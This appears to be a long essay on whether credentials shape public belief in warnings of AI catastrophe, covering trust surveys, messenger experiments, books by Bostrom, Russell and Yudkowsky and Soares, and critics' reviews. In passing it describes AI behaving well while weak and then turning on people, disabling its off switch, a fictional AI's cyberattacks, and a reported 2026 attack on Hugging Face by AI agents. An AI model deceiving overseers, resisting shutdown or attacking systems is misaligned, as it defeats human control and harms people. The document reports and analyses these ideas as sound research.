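Fortune's headline also mentions that Hinton had quit Google, which presents him as a former insider as well as a godfather. Journalists who wanted a critical voice already found former insiders useful. In the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 56% of those citing a company's former employee mainly stressed the drawbacks of AI, compared with 30% of those citing someone who still worked in business.

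Journalists often identified people at Bostrom's institute by their university, as in the British headlines about an "Oxford boffin" (slang for a scientific expert). Readers learn from this label where someone works but not what they have studied. That matters in Bostrom's case, because a reader might reasonably trust a philosopher on the ethics of extinction but want a second opinion on machine learning. Since he left Oxford in 2024, reporters have had to choose between identifying him by his former post and by an institute he founded himself.

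Yudkowsky has no standard nickname. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* introduced him as "a decision theorist" at MIRI. That description fits some of his work, since he helped develop a theory that philosophers have discussed in a leading journal. But it also sounds like an academic profession, and the introduction does not mention that he is self-taught. Horgan did mention that Yudkowsky had never attended college, but he was introducing a long interview and had far more space than a news reporter. Short reports tend to leave out degrees. The Associated Press did not mention Hinton's doctorate when it introduced him, so someone who read the Fox and AP reports would not have learned that Hinton had a doctorate in artificial intelligence and Yudkowsky had no degree.

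## Whether a speaker's status changes what the public believes

A nickname like "godfather of AI" makes a warning more persuasive only if there is a messenger effect, meaning that people's belief in the same message depends on who delivers it. Measuring this effect takes an experiment. Most researchers have instead asked people whom they trust, and the answers may be a poor guide to what changes their minds.

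### Whom people say they trust

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. It ran the poll for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% chose AI researchers at universities and nonprofits or international bodies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ranks university researchers first, followed by international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists; one person in five trusted nobody.

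The institute works to prevent large-scale risks from technology, so it has an interest in showing that the public trusts people outside the AI companies. Respondents also read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned what "many AI researchers believe" about how fast it could arrive. If they read this before the question about trust, it may have prompted them to name researchers.

The most trusted groups in the survey differ by employer, not by education. Yudkowsky, for example, could pass as an AI researcher at a nonprofit, but a self-taught writer without an institute would fit none of these groups. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody. Many of the most worried Americans therefore don't think their worry came from an authority.

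Ranking first in a trust survey can also mean very little. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans by researchers at Bostrom's Oxford institute. In that survey, 50% trusted university researchers to build AI, the highest share for any group, but 49% trusted the US military. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also ranks independent scientists first.

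In February 2024 the research company SSRS asked 1,555 adults for the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania to rate separately how much they trusted various groups "to act in the best interest of people like you". The table gives some of the results from the center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024).

| Group | Trust a lot or a great deal | Trust not at all |
|---|---|---|
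| Medical scientists | 41% | 6% |
| Climate scientists | 39% | 16% |
| Scientists | 36% | 6% |
| Journalists | 16% | 22% |
| Scientists working on AI | 12% | 24% |
| Business leaders | 5% | 30% |

In an SSRS survey, Americans trusted AI scientists less than scientists in general and slightly less than journalists. When asked whether AI scientists "are trustworthy", 28% agreed, 27% disagreed and 45% did neither. By comparison, 54% agreed that climate scientists are trustworthy, and 59% agreed about scientists in general.

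In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) analysed these answers together with a new survey of 1,716 people from February 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Annenberg center, which commissioned the surveys. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in 2025 gave AI scientists an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness and scientists in general 3.56. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in November 2023. The gap in competence ratings was much smaller (3.65 against 3.91), so people seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their ability.

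People who have little trust in AI scientists may still believe a warning from one of them. In the 2024 survey, 59% agreed that AI scientists' work "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Someone who considers the profession reckless may readily believe Hinton when he says its work is dangerous, but might not believe him if he said it was safe.

A University of Wisconsin team (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and measured their deference to science in general. The team scored each person on trust in science, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science benefits society. Of those with high scores, 74.9% supported AI research, compared with 50.2% of those with low scores. The university, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation,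 the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute funded the work.

Deference to scientists made little difference to how risky people thought AI would be. The team asked, "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for… society?" About 48% of the high scorers chose one of the two most worried answers out of five, as did 53% of the low scorers and 44% of those in between. This suggests that people don't simply adopt scientists' warnings, since the most deferential would then have been the most worried. Scientists also tell the public that AI will cure diseases, so a deferential person hears both messages and may not know which to follow.

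Many Americans agree with a warning about AI even when it isn't attributed to anyone. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 agreed with an unattributed statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. That figure probably exaggerates their concern, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one also asked them to endorse doing something about the problem. Even so, a famous speaker would have few people left to persuade of such a mild claim.

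### Experiments on warnings about AI catastrophe

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people receive the same warning of AI catastrophe from a professor, a philosopher and a self-taught writer. The closest studies either changed the message along with the speaker or didn't vary the speaker.

*Paper summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands, about how videos and articles affect belief in AI catastrophe. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing the material. The material, listed in the appendix, included a video of Elon Musk's "last warning" and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking. Even if one of these had worked much better than the other, nobody could tell whether viewers were responding to the speaker or to what he said. With 50 people in each survey, the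 share who became more worried has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested warnings on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July the script cited Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

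For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and possible disasters that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. This suggests that a concrete event can persuade people whom three famous executives could not. But the firm had also made other changes to the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. All three speakers run or own AI companies, so the result is little evidence of how conservatives would react to a professor.

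Larger studies have varied the message but not the speaker. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people on whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about present problems such as bias. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising the public. It also reports little strong evidence that the much-publicised warnings by authority figures had worked. If the subject puts people off, a better-qualified speaker may not help much.

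### Scientists, journalists and universities

The best messenger experiment involving AI is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a journalist, that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much. The fifth group read nothing.

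Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the group that read nothing, the positive text raised ratings by 20.7 points when it came from a journalist and 20.4 when it came from a scientist. The negative text lowered them by 30.4 points when it came from a journalist and 28.4 when it came from a scientist. The difference between the positive and negative texts was about 50 points, compared with at most 2 between the journalist and the scientist. Of the many other questions, only one, about whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI, showed a clear difference between the two sources, and one such result could easily be chance.

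This is good evidence that people don't much mind whether they hear about research from a scientist or a journalist. It is weaker evidence that they don't care about expertise, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, while a self-taught writer who warns of catastrophe often has only an argument.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. Most people can follow the reasons on ordinary political questions like these, so participants had little need to rely on the author's identity.

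In two studies, naming a prestigious university did not make research findings more plausible to lay readers either. For *Plausibility of scientific findings*, Sheremet and Deviatko recruited students through the Russian social network VKontakte and asked how plausible they found brief summaries of real research. In one study, 429 students saw summaries that named either a university from the top tenth of a world ranking or no university. In the other, the summaries shown to 344 students named a top university, one from the sixth tenth or none. A separate test with 91 people confirmed that students considered the higher-ranked universities more prestigious.

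The science journalists in Julia Bottesini's experiment ignored university prestige too, but a Nobel Prize may affect people differently because it belongs to one person, whereas a university employs thousands, good and bad. The students also probably had no strong reason to doubt the findings they read about. A prediction of human extinction is much harder to believe, so people may look more closely at who is making it.

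### Nate Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

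The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to the next, which made it rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

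Those who changed their minds were mostly people who knew little about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

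Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The pattern across the whole audience is stronger, though people rated their own knowledge only after the event, and being persuaded might have changed how much they thought they had known.

The survey can't show whether Soares, Harvard or the argument persuaded the newcomers, because everyone in the room got all three. Newcomers may have found the argument good on first hearing, or they may have trusted a confident author whom Harvard had invited. Either explanation predicts that newcomers will change their views more than experts, who already know the argument and have less reason to defer. Kestin also raised objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, and the two experts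 may have been reacting to him.

The researchers could not separate these influences because they had no comparison groups, such as people who heard the same talk from an unknown speaker or in an ordinary hall, people who heard a different talk, or people who answered the questions twice without hearing any talk. Attendees had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to show that the evening had affected them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unimpressed, the published change is too large.

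Other evidence suggests that neither Soares nor Harvard was necessary to raise people's concern. In a pilot by Noah C. Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. This measure is less demanding than the one at Harvard, because people reported their own change in concern and could easily tell which answer the researcher hoped for.

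### Hinton before and after the Nobel Prize

In his 2008 essay on why people dismissed his ideas, Yudkowsky guessed that credentials alone would start to overcome a stranger's first impression only at about the level of a Nobel Prize. Hinton's career offers a rough test, because he had been warning about AI for more than a year before he won a Nobel in October 2024. If Yudkowsky was right, strangers should have started taking Hinton's warnings seriously only after the Nobel, even though he already had a Turing Award.

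*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement on extinction that Hinton had signed two months earlier. They may have agreed because of the signatories, because of ChatGPT or because the statement sounded sensible, but Hinton's Nobel Prize could not have influenced them, since he did not win it until 2024.

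The Annenberg surveys of February 2024 and February 2025 were conducted before and after the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics was awarded. Walter and colleagues found no significant change in people's overall view of AI scientists, whose average trustworthiness rating was 2.99 before the prize and 2.97 after. AI researchers from Google DeepMind also shared the chemistry prize that same week, so even two Nobel Prizes had no noticeable effect on the profession's reputation.

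But a prize could make Hinton more believable without making anyone trust his colleagues, and these surveys had no questions about him or about catastrophe. Many respondents probably did not know he had won. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites research in which Americans could not name any living scientist. A credential can't influence people who have never heard of it, unless somebody mentions it along with the warning.

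Later polls can't show whether the prize raised fear either, because so much else changed. By June 2025, 47% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read a lot about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. AI models became far more capable, and in July 2026 some of them attacked Hugging Face. Any rise in fear since October 2024 could come from these developments rather than from the prize.

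Bengio could have served as a comparison, since he shares Hinton's Turing Award and much of his worry but has no Nobel. Let H₁ and H₂ be the effect of a warning from Hinton on listeners' estimates of the risk before and after the prize, and B₁ and B₂ the effect of the same warning from Bengio. The prize's contribution would be

(H₂ − H₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

If Hinton's effect had grown from 4 points to 9 and Bengio's from 4 to 7, the prize would account for 2 of Hinton's 5 extra points and general events for the other 3. This assumes that the two men's influence would have grown equally without the prize. Nobody seems to have measured either man's effect before the prize, and it is too late to do so now.

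Yudkowsky's guess therefore remains untested. A speaker without a Nobel Prize can almost certainly change some strangers' minds, since nine of the 15 relative newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates after listening to Soares, who doesn't have one. But they had heard an hour of argument, and Yudkowsky was writing about credentials alone.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the effect of status by giving people the same warning and changing only the description of the person endorsing it. To avoid lying, they could ask a self-taught writer, an Oxford philosopher and Hinton to endorse the warning, then tell each participant about just one of them, without giving a name. Half the participants would read only the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and half would also read the reasons.

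| Description of the speaker | Claim only | Claim with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Professor of computer science who won a Nobel Prize | 1,600 people | 1,600 people |
| The same professor, with no mention of the prize | 1,600 people | 1,600 people |
| Philosopher from Oxford | 1,600 people | 1,600 people |
| Self-taught writer with no degree | 1,600 people | 1,600 people |
| No description | 1,600 people | 1,600 people |

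Another 1,600 people would read about something unrelated, bringing the total to 17,600. Everyone would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe a week before reading and again afterwards. The delay would make it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose or repeat their first answer from memory.

The size of the groups depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

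n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. If σ is 30 points, which is a guess, finding a 3-point difference takes 1,568 people per group. Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 per group, enough to rule out a large messenger effect but not a small one.

The most informative result would be whether giving reasons shrinks the gap between the professor and the writer. Detecting a 3-point change in that gap would normally take twice as many people per group, because it compares four averages instead of two. But if the earlier estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them removes about half of the random variation, and 1,600 people per group are still enough.

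If the professor persuades more people than the writer when both make a claim without reasons, but the gap disappears once participants read the reasons, ordinary readers are behaving much as Yudkowsky recommended with his 2007 equation. If the gap stays the same, they are still using the speaker's description after reading the argument, which might be sensible if they know that they judge arguments badly. Comparing the two descriptions of the professor would test the guess about Nobel laureates. If mentioning the prize doesn't make the professor more persuasive, the guess is probably wrong.

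At the end, participants should also say which kind of speaker they trust most on AI. Comparing these answers with how much each description of the speaker changed participants' beliefs would show whether people in surveys like the Future of Life Institute's say they trust professors only out of politeness.

Such an experiment would still miss one effect of status, because it makes everyone read the text, while people outside a survey choose what to read. The researchers could show another group three headlines that differ only in the speaker and record which one each person opens. A self-taught writer might convince everyone who reads him and still change few minds if nearly everyone opens the Nobel laureate's article instead.

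## The same argument from a philosopher, a professor and a self-taught writer

Nobody has run an experiment in which people of different standing give the same warning, but three books come fairly close. Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) places all three in a long line of works on the catastrophic threats from future AI.

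### What the books share

Bostrom's book builds on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. He argues that an AI with harmful goals might behave well while it is weak, so that nobody switches it off, then turn on people once it is strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn, but warns in his preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

Russell starts with how his own profession works. Engineers give a machine an objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off, so even this harmless task gives it a reason to disable its off switch.

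He thinks engineers could fix this by making the machine uncertain about what people want. Let U be the value of a robot's plan to its owner. If the robot acts at once, the average result is E[U], and if it does nothing, the result is 0. If it lets the owner stop it first, the average result is

E[max(U, 0)],

which is never lower than either of the others. In Russell's example, a robot thinks that booking a certain hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the owner can refuse, the bad 40% of cases count as 0 and the other 60% are worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone. This works only if the owner knows what she wants and the robot stays uncertain, and it is far from clear how to train a large language model to be uncertain in this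 way.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. They say that engineers grow AI instead of crafting it, so nobody can look inside and see what goals it will have. They compare training to evolution, which favoured organisms that survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

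| Step | Bostrom (2014) | Russell (2019) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people in general | Possible, and perhaps very fast near the end | Likely, after more breakthroughs | Predictable, unless somebody stops it |
| 2. It has goals nobody intended | Hard to avoid | Likely if engineers keep giving machines fixed objectives | Almost certain with current methods |
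| 3. It could overpower people | The first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead | People could lose control for good | People would have no chance |
| 4. This is likely within some period | Catastrophe is a plausible default, at an unknown date | Perhaps 80 years until such AI, and disaster is avoidable | Near certain once somebody builds it, at an unknown date |
| 5. Preventing it deserves priority | Research on control | New foundations for AI | A worldwide ban |

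All three books argue that people could permanently lose control of the future if they build AI that is far more capable than they are and has different goals, and that they should therefore work on the problem beforehand. A reader who accepts this argument but thinks extinction is less than certain, or that a ban is a bad idea, disagrees only with Yudkowsky and Soares. That reader could admire Bostrom's book and dislike theirs without caring about academic degrees.

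Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky also didn't reach this claim independently. Russell has credited Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values could threaten the species. Omohundro cited Yudkowsky's call for "friendly AI". So Russell was partly passing on arguments from a philosopher and a self-taught writer, and his agreement is better evidence that those arguments survived an expert's scrutiny than that he found the danger by himself.

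### How critics treated the professors

Although Bostrom held a post at Oxford, critics still appealed to people with more relevant credentials. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, responded to *Superintelligence* in an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers. He then surveyed AI researchers himself and argued that their answers refuted Bostrom.

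Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said the book was influential because it explained the danger clearly, and that Etzioni had not addressed this. Russell, a computer science professor, was asking readers to judge a philosopher by his argument. This was fair, though Russell's name on the reply was also evidence against the claim that experts weren't worried.

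Russell's credentials didn't settle the matter either. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, rejected his argument in the *New York Times* in 2019. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to understand what people wanted from it. Her objection is to step two, and it would apply equally to the same argument from someone without a university education.

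### How critics treated the self-taught writer

*More Was Possible* is Collier's review of the 2025 book for Asterisk, a magazine with many rationalist readers. Collier is a rationalist who worries about superintelligence, and she opens by saying that she is not the person best qualified to judge the book. Her main complaint is that Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. In 2006 he assumed that engineers would design AI by hand and concluded that its values would become alien as it improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares say that AI's values will be alien because engineers grow it. Collier suspects that the conclusion depends little on either premise, since opposite premises lead to it.

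The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the book. Training could produce the wrong goals, and an AI could also change its goals as it learns to think better. Someone who avoided one of these dangers could still run into the other.

Collier's objection about speed is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares devote only two sentences, in the book's introduction, to the idea that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Yet they insist that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each model before building the next. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't need a sudden leap, and the book's story partly supports him, since its AI at first decides not to improve itself. But his argument does need some sharp break between AIs that people can safely study and AIs that could kill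 them. Kraus also looked for a defence of that break and didn't find one.

Kraus objects mostly to the authors' confidence. He thinks nobody knows how hard it is to give AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in taking over, or what society will do in the meantime. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, but its makers do no serious safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus found this implausible, and so far he looks right. People traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to AI agents, though they might not catch a more capable AI that was hiding.

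The *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI and politics, accepts much of the argument and objects chiefly to the writing, which it calls smug. It also asks why a superintelligence would have to exterminate people, given that people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered because of human activity. This is a good but partial answer, because it suggests that weaker species suffer without anybody hating them, but not that every member must die.

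The reviewer also complains that the book's stylistic choices "do not project competence". A famous professor can write badly and still look competent, because readers already know about the professorship. Yudkowsky has no professorship, so readers may judge from his prose whether he knows what he is talking about. A missing credential might hurt a writer in this way even when no critic mentions it.

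The Argument's reviewer refused to judge Yudkowsky as a person, but thought the book proved less than it claimed and needed a better editor. The reviewer found the book barely defended its premise that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Yudkowsky argues that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it before running tests. That analogy is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are that bad.

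General newspapers and magazines paid more attention to who Yudkowsky was. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes his influence on effective altruism and says that his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired an executive at the centre of a cryptocurrency collapse and the leader of a group accused of violent crimes. Those connections have no bearing on whether training gives AI the wrong goals. The same review in The Spectator Australia (2025) begins by saying that people can safely ignore most prophets of doom, but that Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligence seriously. Its subheading nevertheless calls him and Soares "two AI aficionados", a phrase unlikely to appear above a review of Russell.

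The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* introduced Yudkowsky, who has no degree, as a "philosopher and computer scientist". Bostrom is a philosopher and Russell is a computer scientist, so the description gave Yudkowsky both their professions. The Guardian's review noted that the book's warnings resemble those of Hinton and Bengio, which lends them support from people with academic credentials.

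| Critic and book | What the critic says about the author's standing | Does the verdict rest on it? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni on *Superintelligence* | Sets Bostrom against AI researchers | Largely, since he polls those researchers | Most experts disagree |
| Collier on the 2025 book | Founder of the field of AI safety | No, but his unchanged views count against him | Content and certainty |
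| Transformer on the 2025 book | Inspired the founders of leading AI companies | No | Style, then gaps in the argument |
| Kraus on the 2025 book | Influential co-founder of MIRI | No | Confidence |
| The Argument on the 2025 book | Former AI researcher who inspired friends and enemies | No, and the reviewer says so | Missing premises |
| The Spectator Australia on the 2025 book | Early and influential, but an "aficionado" | Partly, as a reason to listen | Weak technical and political analysis |

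Collier, Transformer and Kraus never mention that Yudkowsky has no degree. The critic who relied most on credentials was writing about the Oxford professor.

### What else changed between the books

Much more than the author changed between 2014 and 2025, so we can't safely conclude that reviewers don't care about credentials. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Etzioni could dispute whether anything like superintelligence was coming, but by 2025 several reviewers took that possibility for granted and argued about whether people could control it. Hinton and Bengio, both famous professors, had also begun to warn of catastrophe by then, so critics could no longer say that real AI scientists weren't worried. That may be the only reason Yudkowsky escaped Etzioni's objection.

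The books also differ in tone. Bostrom invites readers in his preface to find his mistakes, while the title of the 2025 book predicts that everyone will die. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the book's thesis, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Jeremy Williams calls the title hyperbolic in his *Book Review* on The Earthbound Report, his environmental blog. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Anyone who says such things will hear complaints about overconfidence, whatever their education.

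The 2025 book is only partly the work of a self-taught writer. Yudkowsky's co-author, Soares, has a degree in computer science and worked as a software engineer at Google, and The Argument credits him with about half the work of making Yudkowsky's style readable. The critics also differ in how well they knew Yudkowsky's work. Collier and Mowshowitz had followed his ideas for years and didn't need his education as a clue to whether he was worth reading, but a newspaper reviewer new to his work might well want one.

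Other experts rejected Bostrom's and Russell's arguments despite Bostrom's post at Oxford and Russell's professorship at Berkeley. Informed reviewers criticised Yudkowsky at length without mentioning his education, which suggests that they found enough to argue about in the book itself. His education may still have influenced them, since the academic reviewers who rejected a paper more often when it carried an unknown author's name presumably also gave scientific reasons.

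A better comparison is between one reader's opinions at different times, because the authors' credentials stay the same. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is a repost of an old review, with a note that the reviewer had changed his mind about the content. He had learned of an experiment in which AI models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time, but only 3% after somebody told them that positive judgments would lead to "punishment". He took this as a step towards AI having goals of its own. His opinion of the prose was as low as before. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a reader who had been underwhelmed by the 2025 book also became much more worried later. Two people are too few to generalize from, but both changed their views while Yudkowsky still had no doctorate.

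### Scott Alexander's list

A writer without the right credentials can cite people who have them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, did this in defense of AI risk as a whole in the May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He recalls that around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in the danger. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and several Oxford philosophers had expressed concern, people objected instead that no real AI researcher agreed.

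Alexander answered with a list of 12 names, including Russell, Omohundro, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and, from an earlier generation, Alan Turing. To qualify, researchers needed a prestigious career in AI and several strong statements about either extreme risk or a "near-term singularity", meaning a period in which machines rapidly overtake people. Because statements about a singularity were enough, the list also included researchers who weren't worried, such as Hans Moravec, who expected robots to replace humanity and welcomed the idea.

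Alexander chose the names by hand, just as the journalists he was answering had chosen theirs, so his list can't show what most researchers thought. But a single name is enough to refute the claim that none of them was worried. One commenter compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, and suggested that optimists about a field are the people most likely to enter it. Alexander replied that if critics dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they will have nobody left to trust. Another commenter correctly pointed out that both groups could be unreliable for different reasons. Still, a critic who rejects both groups has no experts left to cite for his own scepticism.

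Two days later, the list gained an institution's backing when Krakovna (2015) recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, and quoted Alexander's criteria. The article referred readers who wanted to know what experts thought to a selection made by Alexander, a psychiatrist.

Alexander was careful not to exaggerate the dispute. He thought both sides wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. He quoted LeCun, the best-known sceptic, as saying that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising deserved some thought and precautions. The people on his list therefore supported a much milder policy than the ban Yudkowsky and Soares now want, and citing them in favour of the ban uses their authority for something they hadn't agreed to.

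### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has the best-known list of signatories. Its single sentence puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy. This helped it attract signatures, because every extra claim would have given somebody a reason to refuse. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks it is 99%. The signatures therefore show that many prominent people took the danger seriously, but give little indication of how large they thought it was.

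Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the statement and then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He didn't believe that AI would cause human extinction. Most signatories may have meant exactly what the statement says, but his case shows that signing even a single sentence can link people to a stronger claim than they meant to endorse.

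The organisers published only the names of signatories above a certain level of prominence, partly because they expected this to give the statement more authority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights signatories who wrote three standard textbooks, the two most cited computer scientists and three Turing Award winners. The third winner, Martin Hellman, received the award for cryptography, so his prize is much weaker evidence of expertise in AI than Hinton's or Bengio's.

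Hinton and Bengio come first on the list, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each person is labelled either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Chris Olah, who has no degree, is listed as an AI scientist, while the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett are listed as other notable figures. The organisers evidently classified people by their work rather than their degrees, which is sensible for machine learning. But this also makes philosophers look like outsiders in a debate they did much to start.

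Expertise on extinction did little to raise a person's position in the Center for AI Safety's list of 31 May 2023. The environmental writer Bill McKibben is 15th and Russell is 22nd. The musician Grimes is well above both Omohundro and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Ord is about 200th. A later version of the list puts the congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates seventh and eighth, where two AI scientists had been. This order makes sense if the aim is to impress someone who reads only the top of the page, but readers looking for the people who had spent longest on the question would have to look further down.

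Later campaigns have relied on the same two names. One, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. SiliconANGLE (2025) introduced the signatories by naming Hinton and Bengio.

### Endorsements on the 2025 book

The publisher's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as "pioneering researchers". On the same page, the actor and writer Stephen Fry calls the book the most important he has read for years. Ben Bernanke, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, recommended it as clear and compelling. Neither Fry's nor Bernanke's career gives him special insight into whether training will produce an AI with alien goals. They are good judges of whether an ordinary reader can follow the book, and Bernanke knows a lot about institutions that fail to prepare for disasters.

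Some endorsers didn't accept the thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, said he was sceptical that AI's current path leads to extinction, but that his doubts might come from a lack of imagination. Schneier praised the book as sober and readable, two years after saying he didn't expect AI to wipe out humanity. Shoppers who see an endorser's name under a title predicting everyone's death could easily assume that the endorser agrees with it. Publishers also print only the praise, so nobody can tell from the cover how many people read the manuscript and declined to endorse it.

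### Whether this is a contradiction

Yudkowsky's book has a Nobel laureate's recommendation, which is consistent with his claim that a good argument should make its author's authority almost irrelevant. His 2007 equation applies only to a listener who already has the argument and can follow it. Someone holding an unopened book in a shop doesn't have the argument yet, and a recommendation is reasonable evidence for deciding whether to spend ten hours reading the book. By the same rule, a reader who has finished it should more or less forget the recommendations.

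Alexander answers that the sceptics raised the subject. If people refuse to consider an argument because no expert believes it, the only relevant reply is to name some experts. The Center for AI Safety also wants to make it common knowledge that many experts are worried, so that others feel able to talk about the risk. Russell reported before 2015 that senior researchers who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the risk very seriously. A list of experts can make such opinions public, but it does not prove that they are correct.

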